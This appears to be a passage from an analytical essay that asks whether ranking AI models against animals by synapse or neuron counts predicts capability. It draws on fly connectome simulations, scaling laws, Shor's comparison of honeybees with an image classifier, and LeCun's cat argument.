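| Female | each connected pair | 8 to 24 million | 60 to 190 |
| Female | each pair with at least five synapses | 2.6 million | 570 |
| Male | each synapse | 124 million | 12 |
| Male | each connected pair | 25.6 million | 59 |

Merging synapses is probably the better match if neurons just add up their inputs. Bartol's duplicates also support merging, since a second synapse of almost the same size stores almost no new information. But if each branch of a neuron does its own computation, two synapses on different branches can have different effects, and merging them loses that difference.

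Whether to merge synapses that join the same two neurons matters less in mammals, at least in the one region with a good figure. *Morpho-electric diversity of human hippocampal CA1 pyramidal neurons* cites an average of 1.2 synapses per connection in the rodent hippocampus. Merging would reduce the count there by about a sixth, but it reduces the male fly's count nearly fivefold, so it moves flies and mice further apart on the scale.

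A model can use one parameter many times on a single input, which also complicates the count. Cho and colleagues trained a network with the male fly's wiring to add numbers, and it applied every parameter 64 times to each sum. A language model applies its parameters again for each piece of text. Synapses are also used repeatedly over time, so this reuse doesn't distinguish parameters from synapses.

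Many image models apply the same small set of parameters at every position in a picture, whereas a brain needs physically separate synapses for each position. Mineault compares the repeated wiring behind the fly's compound eye to this kind of model. An animal ranking counts every copy of the fly's wiring but only one copy of the model's parameters, which may partly explain why image classifiers need so few parameters compared with the brain's visual regions.

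### Size or training

One answer to the beepower joke was that capability depends on the total computation used in training rather than on size. On this view, learning is a search through possible circuits, and a small network that trains for a long time, like a language model, can search as many as a large one that trains briefly, like an animal's brain. This holds only if the small network is big enough to contain a circuit that works. Most trained networks seem to be larger than they need to be, since engineers can often delete many of their parameters with little loss of performance.

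Published scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, allow a test. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, the model's error in predicting text is roughly

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

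Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The next table gives the results of both formulas for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and an imaginary model the size of GPT-2 trained on unlimited text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.99 |
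| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.95 |
| GPT-2's size | 1.5 billion | unlimited | unlimited | 2.00 |

Llama has a thirty-fifth of Gopher's parameters and comes out about level with it for 1.4 times the computation, so training can make up for a great deal of missing size. Computation isn't the whole story, however. Chinchilla used only slightly more than Gopher and did better in practice as well as in the formula, because Gopher was too big for the amount of text it saw. There is also a limit to how far training can compensate. A model of GPT-2's size would never reach Chinchilla's level, however long it trained. (That last row goes far beyond the data behind the formula, and other researchers have disputed the constants, so the second decimal place deserves little trust.)

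Ranking by training computation would place models very differently. If a mouse has 1 trillion synapses, each passes one signal a second, and each signal counts as one operation, a two-year life comes to about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or some 5,000 mouse lifetimes, although GPT-3 has only about a sixth as many parameters as the mouse has synapses. The comparison leaves out evolution, which did a lot of the mouse's training before it was born, and nobody knows how to count that.

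Networks of the same size, given the same amount of training, can still differ in what they can do. Cho and colleagues compared the male fly's wiring with scrambled versions that had the same number of connections for each neuron and the same training budget. The fly's wiring averaged 93% on unseen sums, and the scrambled versions averaged 68%. On a task that involved matching scenes with descriptions, the fly's wiring scored 62%, the scrambled versions 44%, and a conventional, densely connected network with about as many parameters 9%.

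### What a complete map leaves out

A parameter count covers every value that training adjusted in a model. A connectome is less complete, even when it includes every neuron. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their measured strengths, and simulations generally use the number as a stand-in for strength.

*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) shows that a neuron's response can depend heavily on how synapses are distributed among connections. In a simulation of the male fly, sugar made the neuron that extends the mouthparts fire 51 times a second. After Muñoz Arias shuffled the synapse counts among each neuron's existing connections, the mouthpart neuron fired at most four times a second. The shuffled fly had the same neurons, connections and total synapses, so its place in an animal ranking would not change.

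The stand-in also fails in some circuits. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues simulated a female fly and found that an odour activated 68% of the main cells of the mushroom bodies, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. To get a realistic response, they had to reduce the strength of one class of synapses to 15% of what the map implied.

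These simulations also leave out gap junctions, the electrical contacts between neurons. In a living fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump, partly through gap junctions with the neuron that drives the jump muscle. The map has only 13 chemical synapses between the giant fibres and the jump muscle neurons, counting both sides of the body, and in the simulation the signal didn't get through. It got through after Minnick and colleagues manually added a connection equivalent to about 100 synapses on each side.

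Substances such as dopamine also change how neurons and synapses respond. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, names this chemical modulation among the main gaps in connectome models.

Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for 40 years, but it still isn't enough to predict how the worm's nervous system works. Minnick and colleagues note that measured signals in the worm depart from what its anatomy predicts, and an open project to simulate the whole animal is still under way. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington used a simulated worm nervous system to make a simulated fly body walk, by training an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. Brunton meant this "digital sphinx" as a warning that walking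 is poor evidence that a simulation has captured a fly.

The same problem affects the demonstrations that spread online in September 2026, when programmers connected the male fly's map to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a version of the shooting game *Doom* in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons, neural activity works the controls, and damage to the player triggers two dopamine cells as a training signal. The programmer chose all three links. Developers also have to decide how the neurons behave and whether their connections can change (Popular AI, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, 2026).

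Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to action. The fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had trained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects added so many trainable components around the map that, in his view, the fly's wiring was irrelevant.

Research simulations can run into the same difficulty. Minnick and colleagues put their untrained network in a simulated body, where it reached 95% of odour sources, compared with 18% after they scrambled the wiring. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the set-up and found that a hand-written rule did the navigating, while the network supplied the rule with a single number, the balance between approach and avoidance. Scrambling the wiring would spoil that number and disrupt the navigation even if the wiring did none of the steering,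 so the drop to 18% doesn't show that the wiring can navigate. In his own simulations, the wiring produced several reflexes and, with simplified neurons, a rhythm in the legs, but the fly couldn't stand up or walk on six legs without an added controller.

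## Whether models perform like the animals they are matched with

Saying that a model is the size of a mouse brain suggests that it might be about as capable as a mouse. That follows only if neuron or synapse counts predict ability among animals, and biologists disagree about how well they predict it.

### Counts and ability among animals

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain in 2014, about three times the 86 billion in a human's. But about 98% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Its cortex has only 5.6 billion, roughly a third as many as a human's. Because of cases like this, many researchers prefer to count neurons in the forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals and a differently built counterpart in birds.

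Birds supply some of the best evidence for that choice. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested the self-control of 36 species, mostly mammals and birds. In one test they put food inside a transparent cylinder, so that the animal had to go round to an open end instead of reaching straight for the food. Absolute brain size predicted the scores best. Two years later Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder test to ravens, which did as well as chimpanzees, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Bird neurons are small and tightly packed, and when Herculano-Houzel reanalysed the self-control scores in 2017, they correlated better with the number of forebrain neurons than with brain size.

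Forebrain counts also have an awkward case, the long-finned pilot whale. A 2014 count with the optical fractionator gave about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with about 21 billion in humans by the same method.

*Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), by the research group AI Impacts, compares birds with primates more broadly. It covers two monkeys and two parrots, chosen so that one animal in each pair has about twice as many neurons as the other.

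| Animal | Neurons | Brain weight | Tool use reported in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion | 15.7 g | no |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 billion | 8.8 g | no |
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion | 30.2 g | yes |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 20.7 g | yes |

The survey's 83 participants read descriptions of the animals' behaviour in the wild, with species names removed, and rated how cognitively complex it seemed. Overall, they rated the two animals with more neurons higher and didn't consistently favour monkeys or parrots. That fits the idea that a neuron contributes about as much to cognition in a parrot's brain as in a monkey's.

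Nearly all of the result comes from tool use, where the two animals with more neurons scored about 3.6 points higher. No gap in any other category was larger than 1.5 points, and in the largest of these the owl monkey scored higher than the macaw, which has twice as many neurons. The tool-use scores are also based on a lack of reports, although grey parrots do use tools in captivity. And because the two animals with more neurons also have heavier brains, the survey can't show whether neuron count or brain weight matters.

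Logan, Avin and colleagues object to this kind of evidence in *Beyond Brain Size* (2018). They point out that wild rooks are not known to make or use tools but are very good at it in a laboratory, so what an animal does in the wild depends on what its surroundings reward. Counts of "innovations" are similarly flawed, because many of those recorded for New Caledonian crows were routine behaviours that were new only to the people watching. Controlled breeding has also given mixed results. Guppies bred for brains about 15% larger differed from small-brained ones in some learning tests, but most of these differences depended on the test or on the fish's sex.

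Alternatively, ability may depend mainly on how a brain is organised. Wack (2026) argues in *Beyond scaling* that rodents, primates, humans and whales represent four levels of intelligence, each with a different architecture for feeding back errors, and that adding brain tissue doesn't move an animal from one level to the next. Logan and colleagues draw a parallel with machine learning, where a better algorithm can improve performance more than extra hardware.

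These objections matter most when the difference in counts is small. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly and can plainly learn more, and the count very likely contributes to that. But differences in organisation can easily outweigh a factor of two or three, or even ten, and the placements of recent models between mouse and cat depend on factors of that size.

### Honeybees and an image classifier

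Cotra supported Bio Anchors with the claim that computer-vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, examined this claim in 2021. Shor's study is still the most detailed test of whether models perform like a particular animal they are matched with.

For the bees, Shor relied on a maze experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew through a hole in a sample picture, then saw four more pictures on a far wall, and found sugar water behind the one that matched. The four showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose the identical picture 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The team then replaced the four pictures with new ones, so that a bee that had seen a landscape,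 for example, had to choose a different landscape. The bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, although they had not been trained to sort pictures by kind.

Poor eyesight may have lowered the bees' scores. Shor estimates that they saw each picture at only about 20 by 20 pixels from where they made their choice. They did no better when the match was exact. Some bees also scored well above the average. The two whose scores Zhang's team listed individually got 76% and 85% on pictures they had never seen.

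Zhang's team checked that the bees could tell two pictures of the same kind apart, so they weren't just confusing them. But the bees may have relied on simple cues, such as the horizon in a landscape. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018) filmed bees on a test treated as evidence of concept learning in primates. The bees had to choose patterns by whether one shape was above another. They could turn this into a simpler task by flying a fixed route and inspecting the parts of each pattern in turn. A high score therefore doesn't show that an animal solved the problem the way the experimenters intended.

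The model in Shor's comparison is an image classifier that Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues published in 2019. Given one labelled example of each of five kinds of object, it assigns a new 32-by-32-pixel picture to one of those kinds. It was right 72.8% of the time. The bees scored 60% when choosing among four options, and Shor estimates that they would score about 55% with five. Other models scored up to about 90%, but Shor picked the weakest because its score was closest to theirs. The remaining comparison is how much computation the bees and the model each used.

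The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Shor took the rates for a neuron from a 2020 report on the human brain by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, and assumed that they hold for bees:

computation = synapses × firing rate × FLOP per firing + neurons × FLOP/s per neuron

A billion synapses, each passing 0.3 signals a second at 10 FLOP per signal, come to 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. A million neurons at 10,000 FLOP/s each come to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The total is 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

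The neuron term is more than three times the synapse term, so a ranking by synapses would leave out most of the computation that Shor attributes to the bee. At these rates, a neuron's own processing takes more computation than its synapses do in any animal with fewer than about 3,300 synapses per neuron, and most estimates for flies and bees are well below that. The neuron rate is also the least certain input. Carlsmith's range for it runs from 100 to 1 million FLOP/s, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's internal complexity matters.

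The mushroom bodies contain about a third of the bee's neurons, so Shor then counted only a third of the total, or 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. In a ten-minute test, about ten bees made two visits each, or one visit every 30 seconds, and Shor somewhat arbitrarily assumed that five of those seconds went to looking and choosing. Multiplying the rate by five seconds gives an estimate of 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per choice for the bee. Shor's figure for the classifier is 2 × 10⁷ FLOP, a thousand times less.

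Much of that gap seems to come from an underestimate of the classifier's computation. Shor scaled down a published figure for a similar network to account for the number of layers and the size of the picture, but did not adjust for the width of the layers. He acknowledged that a direct count would probably be more accurate. Lee's network is unusually wide, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 channels in its four blocks. Adding up the multiplications layer by layer gives about 500 million per picture, 25 times Shor's figure. By that count, the bee uses about 40 times as much computation as the model, though at the low end of Carlsmith's ranges it uses slightly less.

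Shor applied the original factor of 1,000 to Bio Anchors by assuming that a transformative model would need one-thousandth as much computation as a human brain. This moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor thought the evidence was too uncertain for such a large change and advised moving the date only to 2045.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the comparison was unfair to bees. A bee also uses its vision to detect movement and judge depth, which the classifier doesn't do, and can probably handle a wider variety of pictures. A bee may also know the right answer but go elsewhere, so one that classifies correctly 90% of the time might choose correctly only 60% of the time. Shah agreed that a transformative model would also be more specialised than a human, but he thought the difference would be much smaller than that between the classifier and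 a bee. He roughly guessed that the factor of 1,000 should be cut to about 20, which he thought would still bring the forecast forward to around 2045.

Shah's discount is separate from the correction for the network's width. Applying both divides 1,000 by 50 and then by 25, which gives 0.8. That leaves the bee and the classifier about level and gives no reason to move Cotra's median.

Researchers can also compare bees with a network modelled on the bee's own brain. A 2017 paper, *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors...*, describes simulated versions of the cells in a bee's mushroom bodies. The researchers recreated experiments in which living bees had learned to tell patterns of bars apart, and gave the model the same patterns. This tests a theory of how simple feature detectors can support complex vision in bees, but it doesn't show whether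 an ordinary model matched to a bee in size is as capable as a bee.

### When models outperform their animals

Cotra also used animals for a much coarser check on her estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model. If the true requirement were ten orders of magnitude (10 billion times) higher than her estimate, the models of 2020 should have been far less capable than a fruit fly. If it were ten orders lower, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds, and transformative AI might have been affordable for years. She saw neither, so she thought an error of that size was unlikely.

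The check relies on Cotra's assumptions about how training scales, as she confirmed when a reader asked. If training data grows in proportion to a model's size, computation grows with the square of the size, so ten orders of magnitude in computation correspond to five in size. If the computation requirement were that much higher, a model with a bee's billion parameters would perform like an animal with 10,000 synapses, close to a roundworm. If it were that much lower, the same model would perform like an animal with 100 trillion, the figure Bio Anchors uses for a human. People can tell these levels of performance apart without careful measurement, but the check could easily miss hundredfold or thousandfold errors in computation.

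In 2021 Karnofsky suggested asking whether the insect-sized models of recent years seemed "as smart as insects", and he saw no conflict with Bio Anchors. He took the bee study as a sign that AI could match even the most impressive things bees do. GPT-3 reminded him of a person who thinks for no more than a second about each word, although he noted that it was much smaller than a human brain.

By late 2026, models were far ahead of any similarly sized animal in mathematics. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents a faster method for a classic computer science problem. The problem is to decide whether many conditions can all hold at once, when each is satisfied if at least one of three true-or-false statements comes out right. The method refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of statements.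 An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size. To match a human brain on the Bio Anchors scale, it would need 100 trillion parameters, ten times the largest number rumoured for any Claude model.

A lead this large suggests that Bio Anchors set the required size too high, but the evidence is limited because no animal reads. Nobody knows what a mouse's trillion synapses could do after training on trillions of words. The comparison is more informative on tasks that animals also perform, most obviously vision.

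Current models are also weakest at vision. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and slightly altered version. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. These results give some support to the view that models are least reliable at what animals do well. But the scores are still high and animals cannot take the exam, so the results do not show that models see worse than a mouse.

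### Whether a model understands less than a cat

LeCun argued in Dubai that models with as many parameters as a cat has synapses hadn't matched the cat's abilities. He said a cat remembers, plans complicated actions and understands its physical surroundings better than the largest language models do. He concluded that AI was missing an idea that more parameters wouldn't supply.

He left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which develops "world models", systems meant to predict what will happen in a physical environment. In a BBC interview published in Arabic (الكرمي, 2026, *الذكاء الاصطناعي 'ليس ذكياً' ، فما هو التالي في الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*), he said that no robot understands the physical world as well as rodents do.

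IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of a talk Yann LeCun gave in Seoul on 12 October, reports his argument that language models excel at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict. He noted that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. Four days after the talk, Anthropic's model found its algorithm, which overturns a hypothesis from the 1990s and so is hard to call predictable. Still, a computer can check each step of a proof, and it has no such way to check whether a robot will drop a plate.

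LeCun's most recent version of the argument compares amounts of data. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from 30 November, reports that he said training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. A large language model is trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each, or up to roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the optic nerves carrying around 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in 115 terabytes by sight, about as much data as the model.

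The same arithmetic turns out differently for a cat. A cat's optic nerves have perhaps a sixth as many fibres as a human's. If the cat is awake for ten hours a day, it takes in between 4 and 5 terabytes in its first year, about a twentieth of what the model reads. A one-year-old cat can hunt, climb and find its way home, so whatever gives it an advantage, it isn't the volume of data. (Much of that volume is repetition anyway, since one moment usually looks very like the next.)

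The kind of training data better explains why a cat-sized model lacks a cat's abilities. A pseudonymous commenter on *LLMs, cats, and fig trees* (Liberman 2026), a linguistics blog post, argues that cats learn from the real world while language models learn from what people have written on the internet, and that this difference matters more than the number of synapses. LeCun would probably agree about the cause. But if the difference in training explains the gap, then matching the cat's size was never a reason to expect the model to have the cat's abilities.

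LeCun has since produced evidence that a model's size can be a misleading guide to its quality. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, he and Randall Balestriero reported in October 2026 that a small model with the right training forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. On the usual animal scale, a factor of 660 covers most of the gap between a honeybee and a mouse.

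### Putting animals and models through the same tests

A fair comparison between cats and language models needs tasks that both can attempt, preferably many, because cats can't answer written questions and language models have no bodies. Logan and colleagues use a definition of intelligence from AI research, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and point out that the few set-ups in a typical animal laboratory cover very little of that range.

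The Animal-AI environment is the best-known attempt to build such tasks for machines. In this simulated arena, made for a 2019 competition, an agent looks for food in versions of experiments psychologists use with animals. It may have to go round a transparent barrier, remember food that has rolled out of sight, or push an object to reach the food.

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with AI agents on the same tasks. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, and both did badly when they had to use tools. The children were much better at detours and at keeping track of hidden food. The agents had learned by trial and error in simulations and were not language models.

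In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models. They gave each model pictures of the arena and let it choose its movements, with no special training. The models completed some of the tasks, but children did better. Neither study tested live animals in the arena, so matching a model with a cat or a mouse still means comparing a simulated test with a separate experiment on real animals. The language models' 2024 results are also a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would do.
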